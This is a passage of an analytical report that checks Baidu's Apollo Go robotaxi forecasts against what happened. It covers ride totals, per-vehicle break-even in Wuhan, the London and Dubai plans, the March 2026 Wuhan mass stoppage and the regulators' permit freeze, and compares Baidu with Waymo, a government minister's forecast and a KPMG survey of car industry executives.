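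Comparison is difficult after March 2026 because Baidu's August release gave cities and kilometres but no rides. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a running total of over 23 million rides. Both that figure and April's 22 million are rounded down, so Apollo Go provided at most about two million rides in the four months between them, less than half the first quarter's rate. Quartr adds that management expected ride numbers to recover as operations resumed.

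*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) lists about 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving for the third quarter, and again no ride total. Kilometres are a poor substitute for one because they include empty trips to collect passengers and test drives, even in cities where nobody can ride yet.

By August 2026 Apollo Go had driven about 15 kilometres for every ride it had given. At that ratio, 34 million kilometres would mean roughly 2.2 million rides, about 30% fewer than in the first quarter. The actual number of rides may well be lower, since Baidu was testing in London, Hong Kong and probably Wuhan at the time.

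The only published order figure was a rise of about 170% in Shenzhen's fully driverless orders over the previous quarter. 潮涌AI points out that Baidu gave no fleet size, orders per car or revenue for the city. The increase could have come from busier cars or from more cars.

### Large-scale commercial use by 2025

In September 2020 Robin Li said he expected large-scale commercial application of self-driving technology within five years, according to NZ Herald. This forecast is less specific, but the ride figures also help in judging it. Li's date matched a government blueprint that called for commercial use of highly autonomous vehicles, in certain circumstances, by 2025. Yang Diange of Tsinghua University did not expect large-scale use of Level 4 vehicles until 2030.

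When Li's forecast came due in September 2025, Apollo Go was giving about 34,000 fully driverless rides a day. The service was commercial and much larger than anything Baidu had done before, but still tiny for a country with dozens of cities of several million people. Li's forecast covered the technology as a whole, so other companies' robotaxis also count towards it. He was closer than Yang if "large-scale" means a real business with regular customers, but too early if it means an ordinary way to get around. His forecast was still better than his city targets, partly because it contained no number.

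### Per-vehicle break-even and profit

In May 2024 Baidu forecast that Apollo Go would break even in Wuhan by the end of that year and become profitable in 2025. In August 2025 Robin Li announced that Apollo Go had reached per-vehicle break-even in Wuhan. If Baidu meant per-vehicle break-even in its forecast, it was at most eight months late, with a delay ratio of no more than about 2. If it meant that the whole Wuhan operation would cover its costs, the announcement does not show that this happened.

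Per-vehicle break-even means that a car's fares cover its direct running costs. 潮涌AI cautions that this does not make Apollo Go profitable as a whole, and that companies differ in which costs they assign to a car. The difference is easy to see in a simple formula. If N is the number of cars, f the fares each one earns, c its direct costs and S the costs that all the cars share, such as software development, then:

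- profit = N × (f − c) − S

When each car only breaks even, f equals c and the first term is zero, so the business loses all of S however many cars it runs. To make a profit, it needs each car to earn a surplus and enough cars for the combined surplus to exceed S.

How the vehicle's price is counted also matters. An RT6 costs 204,600 yuan. Spread over five years, the design life Baidu gave for the Apollo Moon, that is about 112 yuan a day. This works out to less than 6 yuan per ride at 20 rides a day and more than 11 yuan at ten.

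Break-even depends on having enough passengers close together. People stop booking if too few cars make them wait too long, but adding too many cars leaves each with fewer orders. 潮涌AI argues that once Baidu has covered the busiest districts, new cars may take rides from existing ones and spend more time driving empty, so extra orders per added car are a better test than fleet size. A city's operation can break even and then lose money again if it expands or if service stops, as it did in Wuhan in April 2026, leaving the cars without fares.

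The profit forecast for 2025 failed if it is taken to cover the whole business. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q3 2025 earnings summary* reported that in November 2025 Baidu still hoped more cities would reach positive unit economics in 2026, meaning that each car earns more than it costs to run. In August 2026, Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026) listed pushing more cities towards break-even among management's priorities for the rest of the year. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) described a positive gross margin as a goal that managers had only recently put ahead of test mileage and permits.

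Baidu has until 31 December 2026 to meet the forecast that more cities will break even. In late November, 潮涌AI judged that Baidu had not yet shown it could repeat Wuhan's result in a second city.

### London and other overseas targets

Baidu's nearest dated overseas target is London. Baidu and the American ride-hailing company Lyft want to offer public rides there in 2027, but they need regulatory approval and have not confirmed a launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Road trials in the borough of Brent began on 28 July 2026 with safety staff in the cars.

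The 2027 date replaces an earlier one. According to Parameter, the two companies planned in 2025 to bring Apollo Go to Europe from 2026, starting with Germany and the United Kingdom. The Brent trials meet that plan only if testing counts. The start of British passenger service has already slipped by at least several months, and Baidu did not mention Germany in its August 2026 results.

Baidu has moved faster in the Gulf. In January 2026 it planned to expand its Dubai fleet to more than 1,000 cars, according to DoNews. 杨 reports that the fleet doubled in the third quarter, but Baidu did not give the starting number, so the fleet could still be far from 1,000. In Kazakhstan, Baidu has signed only a memorandum to explore a service.

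In London, the companies aim to offer public rides in 2027 and to run cars without anyone on board during the same year. Public rides with a safety operator would meet only the first aim.

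## Why the dates slipped, and how other forecasters did

Baidu took almost three years in China to go from public rides to cars with no staff on board, a step it hopes to complete within a year in London. Its early forecasts gave a date for the finished service and left little time for the stages before it.

| Stage | Date reached | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test car completes a route in Beijing | December 2015 | – |
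| Public robotaxi rides with a safety operator | September 2019 | 3 years 9 months |
| Paid rides with no staff in the car | August 2022 | 2 years 10 months |
| More than 1,000 cars | by May 2025 | about 2 years 9 months |
| Per-vehicle break-even in Wuhan | by August 2025 | about 3 months |

### From a test car to a paid service

A successful test drive is weak evidence that a car can operate without staff. Suppose a car gets stuck once in every 1,000 rides. A demonstration of ten rides would go smoothly 99 times out of 100, but a service giving 34,000 rides a day, as Apollo Go did in the third quarter of 2025, would have to rescue about 34 cars daily. Engineers have to find and fix such rare failures before removing the operator, and that takes a lot of driving.

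Baidu now does some of this driving in simulation. Its Apollo World system can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu launched the system in November 2026, too late to help it meet any forecast that has already fallen due.

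Permits caused a separate delay in each city. A company needs permission to remove staff from its cars, use particular roads, charge fares and add cars. Wuhan and Chongqing allowed paid rides without staff in the car in August 2022. Shenzhen did so in June 2023, but only in its Pingshan district, according to 潮涌AI. Shanghai issued its first eight demonstration permits in July 2025, one of them to Apollo Go, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). Shenzhen did not change its rules to make a citywide service possible until May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). Robin Li's target of 65 cities therefore depended on the decisions of dozens of local governments.

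Baidu also gave up some control of its schedule by relying on carmakers. ChinaTechNews describes this as the usual strategy of Chinese robotaxi companies, which supply the technology and leave partners to pay much of the cost of fleets. This saves capital, but Baidu's plans with BMW ended in disagreement, and BAIC's first approved Level 3 car used Huawei's system. KPMG's *Levelling Up* (2022) describes the same problem across the industry. During an investment boom that peaked in 2017, companies aimed to bring self-driving vehicles to market in less than half the time an ordinary mass-market car takes to develop. Many failed, and their products never got beyond the concept stage.

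The price of the vehicle probably limited profit more than it limited fleet size. The Apollo Moon cost just under 500,000 yuan in 2021, so the 3,000 robotaxis Baidu forecast that year would have cost at most 1.5 billion yuan, about 5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 杨 reports it. Baidu could have afforded the cars but would have struggled to earn the money back. Over five years at 20 rides a day, a 500,000-yuan car costs nearly 14 yuan per ride. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) gives Apollo Go's fare for ten kilometres in Wuhan as 4 to 16 yuan, against 18 to 30 yuan for an ordinary taxi. The RT6, at 204,600 yuan in 2024, cut the vehicle cost to less than 6 yuan per ride, which made break-even possible at those fares.

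Even a cheap robotaxi needs enough passengers to cover its costs. Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen reached a monthly operating profit per vehicle in February 2026, with 23 orders and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day, or about 15 yuan an order, according to 潮涌AI. Apollo Go's reported peak in Wuhan was 20 orders per car per day, but outsiders cannot compare the two properly because Baidu does not publish its fleet size. On the November 2026 results call, Robin Li said Apollo Go would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and make fuller use of its cars, whereas five years earlier his public targets had been for the number of cities.

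### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go's cars began stopping in traffic in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). About 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including the Second and Third Ring Roads, by 数智研究社's count. In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

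One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

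Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the SOS button and got out, according to a local account in FintecDaily. But one who pressed the button several times was cut off each time and got through to customer service only after more than 20 calls, 凤凰网科技 reported.

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. The most detailed explanation, which 数智研究社 reports as fact, is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, and this triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a flaw in the algorithms was also possible. The lost connection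 is likely but unconfirmed, as Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily.

Stopping in the road is more dangerous when a hundred cars do it on ring roads than when one car does it on a quiet street. Zhu said the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside. A draft national standard completed on 16 June contains a similar requirement, that a car that loses its connection would have to bring itself to a safe stop using its own systems, 王 reports. The industry ministry had published an earlier draft in February, so the standard was not simply a reaction to Wuhan.

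Early reports conflicted on whether service had resumed, but on 1 April customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. The company also paused service elsewhere. In late June, service was still suspended in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing but back to normal in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, according to 王.

The stoppage affected competitors too. In April three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so no company could add cars, start a test project or enter another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Pony.ai and WeRide kept running their existing services. The review ended in late June and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits, including one of the first to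 Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could hail them in three districts. FintecDaily reported that users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August Apollo Go updated its terms to warn passengers that the technology was still being tested and that communication failures were a known risk.

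Sources disagree on how far commercial service had resumed by November. That month, local officials told residents that the cars were road-testing ahead of a phased return, which suggests that service had not resumed. But 潮涌AI, which reports this, also writes that some areas had gradually resumed operations. Both accounts could be true if the August rides took place under test permits, or if Baidu had stopped offering those rides by November.

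Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had a similar mass stoppage in December 2025. A power cut disabled traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked roads and emergency vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Waymo responded with a software update. The United States has no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles, and the federal government did not freeze permits as China's government did.

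### How far regulators explain the delay

There is good evidence that regulators slowed Apollo down. KPMG noted in 2022 that China had been slower than other countries to publish rules for autonomous driving, that its traffic law assumed a human driver, and that liability for accidents was unclear. In 2020, Changsha's rules required two employees in each robotaxi, so their presence does not prove the cars needed them. Beijing also gave Baidu and three competitors the same approval for the expressways to Daxing airport. Four companies are unlikely to have become ready at the same time, so the date probably reflected the city's timetable.

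The permit freezes explain less of the delay. Regulators first stopped approvals for several months in late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, according to The Star. That freeze fairly excuses some of the shortfall against the target of 1,000 cars in Wuhan by the end of that year. But the targets of 3,000 cars and 30 cities were due a year earlier, before either freeze. The second freeze, in 2026, followed a failure of Baidu's own system, so it hardly counts as outside interference.

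The cars also had problems in 2024. On 7 July, one collided with a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing against a red light and suffered minor injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. FintecDaily reported that several cars stalled in the street that month and that a map fault interrupted service in August. Fortune (2024) reported that residents were already complaining that the cars caused traffic jams by driving so cautiously.

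Comparing Baidu with Waymo gives a rough idea of how much of the delay regulators could have caused. Waymo, which had permissive local rules and a wealthy parent company, opened rides with no staff in the car to the general public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. Baidu reached the same stage in August 2022, about 44 months after its original target of December 2018. If it had matched Waymo's date, it would still have been about 22 months late. Chinese regulators might explain the other 22 months, but so might any gap in ability or spending between the two companies.

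Baidu forecast that the public would ride in its cars, which required permits, so it was also forecasting approval. A delay caused by a refused permit counts against the forecast as much as one caused by a car that cannot drive, though it is weaker evidence against Baidu's engineers. To separate the two causes, an outsider would need to know when Baidu applied for each permit and how often staff were taking control of the cars at the time.

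### Incentives and early doubts

Baidu usually announced its dates when it had something to gain from optimism. Wang Jing and Jennifer Li gave theirs at business conferences, and Baidu made its forecast of 3,000 cars when it unveiled the Apollo Moon. The April 2017 roadmap was partly meant to attract carmakers and developers, who would want to know when they could use the software. Apollo had about 90 partners by March 2018, according to China Daily. A distant date would have made them harder to recruit, and missing an early one would do Baidu little harm for years.

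This evidence is circumstantial, and incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Robin Li announced the fairly accurate minibus forecast together with the carmaker dates that failed. He had the same reasons to be optimistic about all of them, but the minibus was much easier to deliver.

Some observers doubted the dates from the start. In September 2016 Cendrowski pointed out that Alphabet had spent $12.3 billion on research and development the previous year, against Baidu's $384 million. The Baidu figure looks low for a company with $10 billion in revenue and may cover only one quarter, and neither figure is for cars alone. Cendrowski also doubted that Chinese regulators would move quickly. In June, Korosec had written that California's draft rules, which banned fully autonomous cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal, might push self-driving taxis to other places, perhaps including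 China. Cendrowski's caution about China held up better, and San Francisco later became one of Waymo's main cities.

The best defence of Baidu is that its dates were goals. After giving the three- and five-year dates in 2016, Jennifer Li told her audience, "That's our goal." An ambitious deadline can make engineers drop side projects and give suppliers a common date to work towards, and a company that meets every deadline may be setting them too late. Baidu built China's largest robotaxi service, and it might have moved more slowly with later dates, though nobody can test that.

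This defence would be stronger if Baidu had told the public how likely it was to meet each date, or had set more cautious goals after missing the early ones. KPMG wrote in 2022 that Chinese self-driving companies were setting "more rational development targets and timelines", but Robin Li had set his target of 65 cities only the year before.

### Robin Li and Miao Wei in 2018

Robin Li and industry minister Miao Wei forecast different milestones. Li gave three to five years for fully autonomous vehicles on highways and urban roads, which a few driverless cars would satisfy, while Miao gave eight to ten years for large-scale commercial use.

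Li's forecast period ended on 15 March 2023. Baidu had fully driverless cars on city streets in August 2022, about four years and five months after he spoke, so he was right about urban roads. Baidu's first passenger service on a highway came in August 2023, five months late, for a delay ratio of about 1.1. The delay is longer if those cars had staff on board. Li was nearly right if the service counts even with staff, and this was one of his better forecasts.

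Miao's forecast period runs from about March 2026 to March 2028, so it is too early for a final assessment. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 cars in 2026, according to FintecDaily. Those fleets are small compared with the one million robotaxis that Morgan Stanley has estimated China could have by 2035, as reported by ChinaTechNews. If the present fleets count as large-scale use, it can be said to have arrived slightly before Miao expected. By a stricter standard it has not arrived, and he may prove too optimistic.

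Li and Miao each did better on his own question than he would have on the other's. Li's five years would have been far too short for large-scale commercial use, since Apollo Go was giving only about 8,000 rides a day in the spring of 2023. Miao's eight years would have been more than three years too long for the first driverless cars on city streets. Neither man was a neutral observer, because Li controlled a large part of the industry's effort and Miao's ministry helped regulate it.

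### Google's 2020 goal and a survey of executives

Google was only slightly less ambitious than Baidu. Korosec reported that Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, had said the company wanted to commercialise autonomous vehicles by 2020. Waymo's public service in the Phoenix suburbs met that goal with less than three months to spare, if a small local taxi service counts as commercialisation. Had Baidu set the same deadline for fully driverless rides, it would have missed it by about 19 months.

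Waymo was also ahead in fleet size. It had 800 to 1,000 cars in San Francisco alone at the time of the December 2025 power cut, according to Gioino. Baidu had reported just over 1,000 worldwide seven months earlier. Waymo's cars still had trouble with unusual situations in 2026. One drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February, and another blocked ambulances in Austin a month later.

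A survey of car industry executives, published in November 2021, did better than Baidu's forecasts. KPMG asked when self-driving taxis or delivery vehicles would be commercially available in the major cities of several countries. For China, the answers were:

| Expected date | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 26% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 38% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 25% |
| After 2035 | 9% |
| Never | 2% |

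Paid driverless rides began in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, so the most optimistic quarter of executives were right on a loose reading of "major cities". If the term means Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen together, the answer of 2025 to 2030 looks more accurate, since Pony.ai was operating in all four by April 2026, according to The Star. On either reading, the executives who answered after 2030 or never, about a third, were too pessimistic.

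The executives had an easier forecast to make than Baidu did in 2015, because Apollo Go was already selling rides with staff on board by late 2021. The survey also included no question about how many cars or cities there would be.

Outside forecasters were not reliably more accurate either. KPMG also wrote in 2022 that mass production of Level 3 cars was expected to begin in China that year. The government did not approve the first two models until December 2025, and then only for limited pilots.
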